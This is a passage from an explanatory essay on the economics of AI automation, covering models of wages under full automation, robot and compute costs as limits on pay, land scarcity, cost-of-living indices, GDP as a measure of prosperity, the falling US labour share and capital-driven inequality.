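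The effect on wages also depends on how far automation has gone. At first, people still do many essential tasks, so cheaper machine work makes each worker more valuable. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks left, which lowers pay, as in the part of Kording and Marinescu's wage path where wages fall. Under full automation, pay depends on the cost of using a machine instead.

### When labour stops being scarce

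*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models all three stages together. In the model, production consists of many small tasks, and machines can do those below a level of complexity that rises over time. A machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do.

Let Φ be the share of tasks machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. Each automated task then gets K/Φ machines, and each remaining task gets L/(1−Φ) workers. Workers earn more than machines as long as the second number is smaller. Their advantage disappears when the two are equal:

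K/Φ = L/(1−Φ), which gives Φ = K/(K+L)

With ten machines per worker, this happens when machines can do 91% of tasks. Beyond that point some people do work that machines could do equally well, so both earn the same. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the model's formulas give:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Earnings per machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
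| none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The wage falls by almost four fifths from its peak, although output keeps rising. Investment can delay the fall. With 20 machines per worker, the wage at 80% automation is 7.7 instead of 3.7. The path of wages therefore depends on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

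| Automation | Wages |
| --- | --- |
| 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| a rapid burst, with some hard tasks left over | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages recover because investment catches up with automation and makes labour scarce again. Automation is the only technological progress in these simulations. When Korinek and Suh also let machines do research, wages and the returns on machines both rise.

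The final wage of 1 is less well supported than the hump shape. Korinek and Suh conclude that wages would end up low, but Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, objects that equally reasonable parameters could give a very different level. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the parameters he and Suh chose.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, which receives 10% of income, to their first scenario, in which automation is slow. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine, even though some tasks always need people. This happens because the fixed input lowers the return on new machines until investors stop adding them, while automation continues.

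*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that diminishing returns of this kind would prevent capital from growing indefinitely and so keep labour's share of income from vanishing. The same happens in Korinek and Suh's model, where workers keep a share of income but the economy stops growing.

### Pay limited by the cost of compute

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines the last stage of automation, when AI can do all work and compute keeps growing. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless more of the task is done or its price rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. If the economy can keep growing without either, the task is supplementary, which may be true of crafts and hospitality. AI must eventually take over all bottlenecks, because human working hours cannot keep pace with compute. People may keep doing some supplementary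 work.

In the simplest case, where every task is a bottleneck, output can be worked out in four steps:

1. Suppose AI needs α units of compute to replace one person at a task. The amount of work done is then L + Q/α, where L is the number of people and Q the compute used on that task.
2. Each person therefore frees α units of compute for other tasks and can be counted as α units.
3. People add most by doing whichever of their tasks has the highest α. Call that number c.
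4. With constant returns to scale, doubling all resources doubles output. Total output is therefore A × (compute + c × workers), where A is the output from one unit of compute.

Before AI can do everything, extra compute can make workers more valuable. But in the final formula, compute is just added to workers' contribution, so a worker earns A × c no matter how much compute there is.

Suppose ten workers can each do the work of 5 units of compute, and each unit produces $2 of output an hour. With 1,000 units of compute, total output is $2,100 an hour, each worker earns $10 an hour, and labour's share of income is 4.8%. If compute grows to 100,000 units, output rises to $200,100 an hour and each worker still earns $10, but labour's share falls to 0.05%.

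The cost of compute also limits wages for supplementary work, because firms would automate the work if people charged more than that. Restrepo doubts that customers would keep refusing very good machines, and assumes that a preference for human contact means the task takes more compute to automate.

#### Cheaper AI and the limit on pay

The limit can fall quickly in dollars. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. At that rate, work that takes $100 of compute today would cost less than $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two.

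The cost of the compute that could replace a worker limits the worker's wage, but the amount of goods this limit can buy does not have to fall as AI improves. If software becomes ten times more efficient at every task, a tenth as much compute can do the worker's job, but each unit of compute also produces ten times as much, so the limit buys the same amount of goods. Workers lose if AI improves mainly at their tasks, or if they need things that compute cannot make cheaper, such as land.

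#### Could average wages still rise?

Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as in an economy without AI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before, they would make 1% of the old output, assuming constant returns to scale. A competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so these workers must add at least that much where they are, and their wages equal what they add.

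The proof applies to total wages, so individual workers can still lose, especially when AI becomes able to do the last task for which their skill was scarce. Pay adjusts gradually if compute limits automation, but it can drop suddenly when new software arrives if the software was all that was missing. In Edhan and Hellman's model, average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise near full automation, even as job losses reduce total labour income.

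Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, a comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation. Both claims can be right, as in Korinek and Suh's model, where the final wage of 1 is no lower than the wage with no automation but far below the 4.7 that workers earned when machines could do 70% of the tasks.

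Thompson and colleagues also question whether returns to scale are constant when production needs minerals, space and energy. Restrepo concedes that people in the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for these inputs. He replies that AI would help expand their supply, and that wages and land income together would still rise. But that total could rise even if wages fell, so people who own no land could still be worse off.

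They also criticize Restrepo for taking the growth of compute for granted. They cite a computer vision study that found people would remain cheaper than machines at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A 13-fold yearly decline would shorten that time considerably. But Epoch AI's figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, and the cost of installing cameras in a bakery may fall more slowly.

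### A robot that costs $1.15 an hour

In physical work, the cost of a robot sets a similar limit. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, lasts 20,000 hours, uses one kilowatt of power and works as well and as fast as a person. If electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the cost of an hour's work is:

$20,000/20,000 + 1 × $0.15 = $1.15

Repairs and interest would add to the cost of a robot. Once robots are plentiful, an employer who doesn't care whether a person or a robot does the work would pay a person at most $1.15 an hour, or $2,300 for a year of 2,000 hours.

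Whether anyone could live on that depends largely on land. Suppose a person now spends $7,200 a year on plain food and a room, growing the food takes a tenth of a hectare, and robots cut every cost except land by 90%. In the last column below, farmland rents for $18,000 a hectare, which is what the solar operator in the earlier example could afford to pay.

| Yearly amounts | Now | Robots, same land rents | Robots, higher farmland rent |
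| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land for food | $300 | $300 | $1,800 |
| Other costs of food | $2,100 | $210 | $210 |
| Land for the room | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Other costs of the room | $3,600 | $360 | $360 |
| Total | $7,200 | $2,070 | $3,570 |
| Pay for 2,000 hours | $40,000 | $2,300 | $2,300 |

If land rents stay the same, the person has $230 left, which might buy more software and online advice than a well-paid person uses today. If farmland costs as much as in the last column, the same pay does not cover both food and a room. The budget is hypothetical, but it shows that very low pay can be enough to live on if land stays cheap.

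Expensive electricity harms workers less than expensive housing land does, because it also makes robots more expensive. At $1.00 per kilowatt-hour, the robot would cost $2.00 an hour, and the limit on yearly pay would rise by $1,700. That would cover the extra cost of electricity for anyone who used less than 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, including the electricity used to make their food and other purchases. Expensive housing land doesn't raise the limit on pay, because robots don't need housing.

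### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below the minimum a person needs to survive. Their company, Mechanize, aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They think most people will still be far richer, because they will live on investments, rents and government payments. People whose only income is their wages would be at risk.

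In the earlier example with fixed land, a tenfold increase in work cut pay by 37%. If AI and robots multiply work a thousandfold, pay falls by 75%, or by 29% if land's share of income is 5% instead of 20%. Better technology could make up the loss if it raised output fourfold in the first case and 1.4-fold in the second.

In this calculation, pay could fall below the cost of food. At the 80 kilowatts per hectare assumed earlier, solar panels on the tenth of a hectare that feeds one person could instead power eight one-kilowatt robots. Running day and night, the robots would together work about 35 times as many hours as the person. Once emptier land had run out, a landowner who cared only about income might well choose the robots.

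#### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which had survived many inventions before engines replaced them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. But goods and passengers arriving by train still needed horses for the rest of the journey, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Tractors and lorries then took over nearly everything horses did, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%.

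A common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. So the horse is useful, but the farmer will keep it only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than its upkeep costs. In the same way, comparative advantage gives people something useful to do but doesn't guarantee them a living wage.

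Restrepo explains that if people traded with an AI economy large enough to make every kind of good, that economy would set relative prices, and people would have to sell their work for what the compute needed to do it is worth. Involving people at all may also cost too much. In the interview with Trammell and Imas, Patel suggested that people would be too slow and unreliable for firms organised around AI workers, which think thousands of times faster.

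Econlib argues, more hopefully, that limits on land, capital and electricity will keep compute scarce, and that transistors can become at most about 140 times denser. Scarce compute would support wages. But if compute is scarce because land and electricity are, food and housing will probably be expensive too.

*You are not a horse* argues that demand for human labour can reach zero only if nothing people buy involves human work anywhere in its supply chain. This makes a complete end to employment unlikely, but people could have jobs and still be unable to pay their rent.

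The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but tractors still replaced farm horses. The costs of stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time probably did not fall as much. AI could lower the cost of human necessities more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse, but land for housing would still be the hardest necessity to make cheaper.

### Why standard models disagree

Trammell points out that total wages are output multiplied by labour's share of it. Nearly all models agree that full automation would greatly raise output and lower the share. Whether wages rise depends mainly on how perfectly machines replace people and whether production needs inputs that cannot grow. The formulas below illustrate his cases for one worker and one unit of land (T), as the number of machines rises from 1 to 10,000:

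| Output | Machines replace people | Fixed land | Wage | Final labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (√K + √L)² | imperfectly | no | 2 → 101 | 1% |
| (√K + √L)^1.6 × T^0.2 | imperfectly | yes | 1.2 → 12.8 | 0.8% |
| K + L | perfectly | no | 1 → 1 | 0.01% |
| (K + L)^0.8 × T^0.2 | perfectly | yes | 0.70 → 0.13 | 0.008% |

Machines can produce without people in all four cases. In the first two, they replace people imperfectly: a person still adds something that a machine does not, and this becomes more valuable as machines multiply. The last two cases differ only in whether production needs land. The wage stays constant if it doesn't and falls by 82% if it does. In the first two cases, needing land slows the rise in wages but doesn't reverse it with these numbers, though it could with others.

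These wages are measured in output. In the second row, the wage rises about tenfold and land rent about 530-fold, so an hour of work buys more than ten times as many goods in general but rents only a fiftieth as much land.

Barnett commented on Trammell's essay that he had almost exactly the same conditions in mind for falling wages, namely limited resources and near-perfect replacement. He considers them fairly plausible in the long run, while Trammell takes no position. Trammell also notes that natural resources currently receive a small share of income, so it is reasonable to ignore them in an economy not much larger than today's. An economy with a thousand times as much machine work would be far outside that range.

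Even if land is not scarce, wages can fall for a time because equipment is scarce. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a perfect substitute for labour that works with ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools. If that capital receives a third of income and its quantity stays fixed, a tenfold increase in the combined work of people and AI cuts wages by 54%. Wages recover fully once this capital has also grown tenfold.

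Investment in equipment may not help human workers if it all goes to robots. Trammell describes an economy with two ways of producing things, one using machines alone and the other using people with tools. If machine-only production improves much faster, investors move their money there, and workers are left with fewer tools. The discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* contains a similar model, in which a third of the income from human production goes to the owners of the tools. If machine-only production improves by 10% a year, human production must improve by about 3.3% a year to keep wages level. If human production improves by only 2% a year, wages fall by about 2% a year, even with no shortage of land.

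## Measuring living standards when prices diverge

Automation could let an hour's pay buy far more goods in general but far less land. Whether a worker in that position is richer depends on how much land, and how much of everything else, they need to buy. Statisticians combine such diverging prices into one number, a price index, by weighting each price change by the share of spending that goes on the good:

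new cost of the old basket / old cost = sum of (budget share × new price / old price)

### One set of prices, two inflation rates

Suppose land-heavy goods such as housing and food double in price, manufactured goods halve, and digital goods fall by 95%. A low-income family and a high-income couple face exactly the same prices but divide their budgets differently:

| | New price / old price | Family's share | Couple's share |
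| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-heavy goods | 2 | 60% | 30% |
| Manufactured goods | 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| Digital goods | 0.05 | 20% | 40% |
| New cost of what $100 used to buy | | $131 | $77 |

The family pays 31% more for its old basket and the couple pays 23% less.

The average change in costs across the two households depends on how they are weighted. Most official indices weight households by how much they spend. Britain's Office for National Statistics calls these weights "plutocratic", and also publishes Household Costs Indices with "democratic" weights, which count every household equally. If the couple spends four times as much as the family, average costs fall by 12% with plutocratic weights and rise by 4% with democratic ones. That ratio is realistic for the United States, where the richest fifth of households spent an average of $159,512 in 2025 and the poorest fifth $37,935,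 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026).

### When households change what they buy

People don't keep buying the old basket when prices change this much. If the elasticity of substitution is one, a household keeps its budget shares constant, and the cost of staying equally well off is each price ratio raised to the power of its share, multiplied together. For the family this is 2^0.6 × 0.5^0.2 × 0.05^0.2 ≈ 0.72, so its costs fall by about 28%. The couple's fall by about 70%. Lower elasticities give less cheerful results:

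| Elasticity of substitution | Family's cost of living | Couple's cost of living |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the old basket) | +31% | −23% |
| 0.5 | +7% | −47% |
| 1 | −28% | −70% |

The family breaks even if its elasticity of substitution is about 0.6. If the elasticity is 0.26, as Comin and colleagues estimate for American households, the family's costs rise by 20%, though the sectors in their study don't match these categories.

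The 28% gain also looks odd given how the family is assumed to spend its money. It still spends $60 of every $100 on land-heavy goods, which now buys half as much housing and food as before. It also gets twice as many manufactured goods and twenty times as many digital ones, and the formula counts the overall change as a clear improvement. But the formula leaves out the minimum needs that real families have. If this family needed at least five sixths of its old housing and food, those goods alone would cost $100, its entire budget.

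### What households actually spend

The family's 60% is close to the actual share for poor households, but the couple's budget is unlike that of any large income group. In official US data for 2021, rents, food at home, household energy and motor fuel made up 56% of spending by the poorest fifth of urban households and 45% by the richest fifth. Rents here include what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Communication, education and recreation together made up 11% and 14% respectively, and much of that spending is not digital.

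Suppose we count all of that 11% and 14% as digital and everything left over as manufactured, which is generous, since the remainder includes insurance and hospital care. With the same price changes, the old basket then costs 29% more for the poorest fifth and 11% more for the richest. The gap between rich and poor is smaller than in the invented example, but both groups pay more, because digital goods are too small a part of either budget for a 95% price cut to offset a doubling of rents.

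Some of the increase does not raise what households actually pay. A homeowner without a mortgage does not pay the higher rents, and probably owns a more valuable house because of them. More than half of the poorest fifth rent their homes, compared with 17% of the richest fifth.

Much of poor households' extra spending also goes to housing. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel report that the poorest fifth of American households spent $1,282 more in 2024 than in 2023, including $620 more on housing.

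Measured differences in inflation between income groups have been modest so far. Between 2006 and 2023, prices rose by 2.66% a year for the poorest fifth of urban Americans and 2.38% for the richest fifth, a gap that added up to nearly 8 percentage points. These figures may understate the gap because statisticians vary only the spending weights between groups. BLS's *R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage* notes that all groups are assigned the same shops, rental units and prices. If rents for cheap flats rise faster than rents for expensive ones, the index for poor households does not reflect the difference.

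In Britain, rising energy prices can quickly open a gap between the inflation rates of low-income and high-income households. In the year to June 2026, costs rose by 2.7% for low-income households and 2.8% for high-income ones. After the regulator raised its cap on energy prices in July, the ONS figures for the year to September were 4.1% and 3.7%. Electricity, gas and other fuels accounted for 0.46 percentage points of the rise for low-income households and 0.24 points for high-income ones.

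Over longer periods, inflation has varied more with how households pay for their homes than with their income. *Homeowners with mortgages hit hardest by inflation over five years* (Coles, 2026) reports that costs rose over five years by 33.9% for low earners and 33.6% for high earners, but by 37.6% for households with a mortgage and 30.7% for private renters. Higher interest rates contributed to the rise for households with mortgages (Tuahene, 2026, *Rising rates push mortgaged households to highest inflation over five years*). An AI boom that raised interest rates could also increase their costs.

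### Where cheap digital goods can replace expensive ones

After the price changes in the example, the digital goods the family already used cost it $1, so making them free would save only that dollar. Digital goods can help much more if they reduce the land, energy or human time a household needs. The family's housing, food and energy now cost $120. A design that provided the same comfort with a quarter less of each would save $30, more than the family ever spent on digital goods, and lower its total bill from $131 to $101. Better insulation plans, heating controls and crop management are plausible examples, though someone would still have to install the insulation.

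Remote work can have an even larger effect for some people. Someone who moves from a city flat at $1,800 a month to one elsewhere at $900 saves $10,800 a year, more than most people spend on software in several years. If many people moved, rents would rise in the cheaper towns, but more land would become useful for housing, much as it did when railways and trams spread before 1914. This remedy is weakened because the jobs people can do remotely are also the ones AI can most easily take over.

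Online medical advice can replace some appointments and save patients an unpaid morning off work, but it can't replace a hip operation. An AI tutor can replace a private lesson, but it is a poor substitute for a primary school, which also looks after children while their parents work.

### Why real GDP can part ways with prosperity

Real GDP, a country's output adjusted for price changes, is the usual measure of how much richer a country has become. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that it could be a very poor guide to a future with advanced AI. Leaving aside saving, government and trade, its growth rate is a weighted average:

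real GDP growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

This works well if everyone has the same tastes and richer and poorer people buy goods in the same proportions. Higher real GDP then always means people are better off, and the order in which goods improve makes no difference. Neither condition holds in reality.

Trammell's example starts with an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year once there are more than a handful. People can enjoy only so much of either food or music. As food becomes more plentiful, an extra meal quickly loses value, and people spend a growing share of their money on quartets. Real GDP growth is 3% a year when quartets take half of spending and 1.4% when they take 90%, and it eventually approaches 1%. People have as much food as they would have had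 without quartets, and they have music as well, but their economy appears to be doing worse.

If quartets take a constant half of spending for 50 years, real GDP grows 4.4-fold, compared with 11.5-fold in an economy that never invented them. If the musicians then retire and nobody replaces them, real GDP falls and the gap widens. Both economies now have the same food and nothing else, but official statistics show the one that never had quartets as much richer.

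This resembles the Baumol effect because spending moves towards a good whose quantity grows slowly. But Baumol's slow sectors existed all along, while the slowdown in Trammell's example comes from a new good that makes people better off.

Trammell accepts that countries with higher GDP tend to be better places to live, and that later decades tend to be better than earlier ones. But he argues that, between two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower growth. One reason is that researchers who work on many different goods improve each of them more slowly. Another is that manufacturers often learn by doing, and may learn slowly while they make only a few units of a new product.

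It is much less clear how often this will happen. Some new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown faster than most old ones, and Trammell does not try to estimate the correlation between GDP and prosperity across possible futures. His growth forecast is very uncertain. He thinks full automation is likely and that real GDP growth could then become millions of times faster than today, but his median case is a peak of about ten times today's rate. He sees a roughly one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, will be a permanent bottleneck.

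The forecasts of 10% or 30% growth in earlier models are therefore weak evidence about whether a typical household could afford a larger flat. Living standards could also rise explosively without explosive growth in measured GDP.

Going back to fixed weights would not solve the problem. Trammell points out that if we valued output at old prices and somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, the economy would appear to have grown enormously. Valuing today's computer chips at the prices of a few decades ago would have a similar effect.

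### Free goods are a different problem

GDP also has more ordinary gaps. It counts a restaurant meal in full but leaves out the work of cooking at home, and it records free online services at a price of zero. It can even fall when people become better off. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 smartphone that does both jobs equally well. They are $200 better off, but unless statisticians adjust for the phone's quality, their purchases add $200 less to GDP.

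*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to add the missing benefits. The researchers offered 2,885 American Facebook users a payment, varied at random from $1 to $1,000, to give up the site for a month. They carried out the choices of one participant in every 200 and checked that those who took the money stayed off the site. The median user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook for the month.

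Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate from these answers that Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to yearly growth between 2003 and 2017. The range is wide partly because they had to estimate what the 2017 version of Facebook would have been worth in 2003, before it existed.

Brynjolfsson and other researchers applied the method to AI chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). The average payment people wanted for giving up chatbots for a month rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. With 115 million adult users, that comes to about $172 billion a year. A minority who value AI very highly account for most of this total, since the median was only $11.40 a month, or about $137 a year. By comparison, average spending on rented homes across all American households rose by $612 in 2025.

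Surveys like these can make up for the missing price of a free good. But Trammell's objection would remain even if they worked perfectly, because it comes from how tastes differ between people and change with income. For example, a complete GDP-B would still show slower growth after the invention of string quartets.

### Measures closer to human welfare

Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP. He suggests using energy consumption to track how fast people use up natural resources. He and Jones have also proposed a measure of well-being based on interest rates and how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. But it seems simplest to measure directly whether automation leaves people adequately housed, fed and cared for.

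A common measure of housing costs is the share of income they take. *Housing Cost Burdens in 2024*, from the US Congressional Research Service, calls a household cost-burdened if it spends more than 30% of its income on housing and severely burdened if it spends more than 50%. Burdens are most common among the poorest households. The thresholds are crude, though. A household that spends 40% of $300,000 has $180,000 left, while one that spends 40% of $20,000 has $12,000. A better measure would compare what is left with the local cost of food, energy and care.

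| Area | What to record | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Housing | income left after housing costs; people per room | long journeys to work from cheap areas |
| Food | how many households skip meals for lack of money | poor diets |
| Energy | how many can't keep their home at a safe temperature | debts run up to pay the bill |
| Care | waiting times; hours of help received by those who need it | quality, and unpaid care by relatives |

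Statisticians could also apply Cox and Alm's method of pricing goods in work time to a fixed basket of essentials. Suppose the basket costs $2,000 a month and pay is $20 an hour, so a worker needs 100 hours to earn it. If the basket's price rises by 31% and pay by 10%, the worker needs 119 hours. Falling software prices would barely change this figure if the basket contains little software. Statisticians would need to update the basket only occasionally, because basic needs for space, warmth and food change slowly.

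The number of working hours needed to buy a basket of goods can't measure living standards for people without jobs, who could be most people after full automation. The basket's cost as a share of total income, including investment income and government payments, would still be informative.

All of these measures should be reported by income group, since an average can improve while the poorest fifth become worse off. The British figures are a reason to report them by housing tenure as well.

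### Goods valued for rank

Positional goods are goods that people value partly because others have less of them or a worse version. Examples include a place at the most selective school, the best table in a restaurant and a house in the most sought-after street. Economic growth cannot raise everyone's rank, since only a tenth of children can be in the top tenth of their year.

Suppose 100 families bid for 10 places at a school, and everyone's income doubles. If they all double their bids, the same 10 families win and the places cost twice as much. A statistician would correctly record no growth in the quantity of places. If positional goods like these took up half of all spending and the quantity of everything else grew by 10% a year, real GDP would grow by 5% a year.

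Competition for rank can also waste resources. If every pupil spends another ten hours a week preparing for an entrance exam, their ranking may not change, though the extra learning may still be worth something. The same is true of AI tutors, which could teach every child more mathematics without getting more of them into the school.

A good can be scarce without being positional. Most people would enjoy a quiet beach even if nobody envied them, and a bigger home is useful whatever the neighbours have. The distinction matters for policy because building more flats relieves a shortage of space but not a shortage of prestigious addresses. In practice, people often value a good both for its own sake and for its exclusivity. Bidders in Imas and Madarász's T-shirt auction, for example, wanted the shirt itself but also offered extra for exclusivity.

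Redistributing income can change who gets positional goods without creating more of them. But people can invent new kinds of rank. Someone who will never own the best house in town may be the best chess player in a club or a respected member of a choir, and a richer society with more free time could support many more clubs and choirs.

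## Who receives the income from scarce inputs

Every price a household pays is income for somebody else. When rents rise, landlords gain what tenants lose, and a family that owns its home is mostly unaffected. The effect of automation on a household therefore depends on what the household owns as well as what it buys.

### Following the price of one task

In the earlier example, a customer paid 25 cents for an AI contract check. If the chip's owner pays the household price for electricity, the money divides like this:

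| Part of the price | Who receives it | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 cents for chips and buildings | cloud companies, which pay the makers of chips and memory | more chip factories |
| 1 cent for electricity | power companies | more power stations and grid connections |
| 5 cents towards training | the AI developer, which has already spent it on compute and researchers | more customers for each model |
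| 6 cents of profit | the AI developer's shareholders | rival models |

If a person used to charge $40 to check the contract, that person loses that income and the customer saves $39.75. If the customer spends the savings on a flat with a better view, the money goes to a landlord, who may have nothing to do with AI.

A shortage shifts income towards whoever owns the scarcest input. In 2026 the owners were often memory chip makers. Two of the three largest, Samsung and SK hynix, are South Korean, so part of what American companies spend on data centres goes to shareholders in South Korea.

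It is less clear how much AI developers will keep. In the interview with Patel, Imas contrasted electricity, which mostly benefited its users, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the gain. He expects AI to be more like electricity if freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones.

### The fall in the US labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income.

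The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead calculates the labour share by dividing workers' compensation by the output of businesses outside farming. Its figure for the second quarter was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that corporate earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter, while GDP grew by 6% in money terms. Those growth rates imply that earnings were about 11.5% of GDP a year earlier.

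Some economists doubt that the labour share has fallen over the long run. Imas told Patel about a paper that finds no decline once the accounting rules are held constant. These rules matter because treating a company's software as an investment instead of a running cost, for example, raises its recorded output and profit but not its workers' pay. But the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, quoted in Jayakumar's *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (2026), found that the US labour share in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression. Accounting changes are also unlikely to explain the latest fall, from 53.7% to 52.8% in a single quarter.

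Sources also dispute where the income went. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* reports that rental income rose by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68%, and attributes the faster growth in rental income to a lack of housing construction. The rental figures include the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. But rental income is too small to explain much of the fall in workers' share of income. If it began at 4% of all income and everything else grew by 68%, its share would have risen by only about half a percentage point. The BLS measure of workers' share excludes owner-occupied housing, and it has still fallen to a record low.

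AI is probably not the main cause of the decline in workers' share of income since 2000, much of which happened before chatbots existed. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains predate AI. The data-centre boom may have added to the fall in 2026 by raising profits, even if AI has replaced few workers.

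### Who gets the land when people own different things

Song derives a simple rule for how much of a scarce good, such as land, each person can use once people have bought their automated goods:

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

Purchasing power here means the money a person has left after buying automated goods, excluding income from land. People spend a fraction δ of their remaining budget on land. If δ is one half, purchasing power and ownership matter equally.

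Suppose there are two people, one with 80% of the purchasing power and one with 20%, and δ is one half. The result depends on which of them owns most of the land:

| Who owns the land | Land used by the richer person | Land used by the poorer person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The richer person owns 80% | 80% | 20% |
| The poorer person owns 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Each owns half | 65% | 35% |

Dividing land equally reduces inequality when the same people are rich in both land and purchasing power, but increases it when rents had made up for poorer people's low income from other sources. In Song's simulation with 200 people, equal land ownership lowers the Gini coefficient of access from 0.23 to 0.12 in the first case. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has almost everything.) In the second case, if land and purchasing power offset each other exactly,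 equal ownership raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.12.

The first case is more realistic for a whole country because people with high incomes usually own more property too. Exceptions include a retired farmer with valuable fields and a small pension. A land reform that ignored people's other income could leave the farmer poorer than the neighbours it was meant to help.

### When compute owners keep a scarcity rent

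Owning compute affects access to land only if the compute earns a scarcity rent. Suppose a country's data centres can answer a million questions an hour at a cost of 1 cent each, including a normal return on investment. If people want to ask only 800,000 questions at that price, competition keeps the price at 1 cent and there is no scarcity rent. If they want to ask 1.5 million, the price rises until they ask only a million. If that price is 5 cents, the owners earn a rent of 4 cents per question, or $40,000 an hour.

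If better software lets the same chips answer two million questions, the rent disappears. But if it also makes the answers so useful that people want four million at 1 cent each, the rent remains. Patel gives a similar explanation for why old chips still rent for so much.

In Song's simulation with a lasting limit on capacity, a person who owns an extra 10% of all compute can use about 3% more of the land. When technology relieves the shortage, owning compute makes almost no difference.

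Even if the rent on compute lasts, chip owners have to keep buying new chips to collect it. By one estimate, AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, leaving about a sixth after five years. Land can earn rent for generations without being replaced.

### Inequality when capital replaces labour

Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

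Until now, new machines have needed workers to run them, so saving by the rich has raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which has limited inequality. Once robots can do the work, saving no longer shifts income towards workers in this way.

Under full automation, the distribution of income would therefore come to resemble the distribution of capital, which is much less equal. Trammell and Patel report a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Shares in public companies are more concentrated still:

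| American households by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock, 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

Property, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of the population. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because they play no part in making robots or computers. They note that the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. They may be too pessimistic about homes in popular cities, where richer buyers could still bid up prices.

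Ordinary savers also find it hard to invest in young companies. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. But in the later interview with Patel, Trammell said it was still fairly easy to own a broad share of the economy, and guessed that it would become easier.

#### Why the biggest savers could own most

Suppose two families each own $1 million, earn a 10% return on their wealth each year and have no wages. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, so their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year. After 50 years the first family has $74 million and the second has $11 million, so the first owns 87% of their combined wealth.

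A small group of savers could eventually own most of an economy. If people who reinvest 90% of their returns start with 1% of all wealth and everyone else reinvests half, then at a 10% annual return the savers own half of all wealth after about 123 years. At a 30% return, it takes about 46 years.

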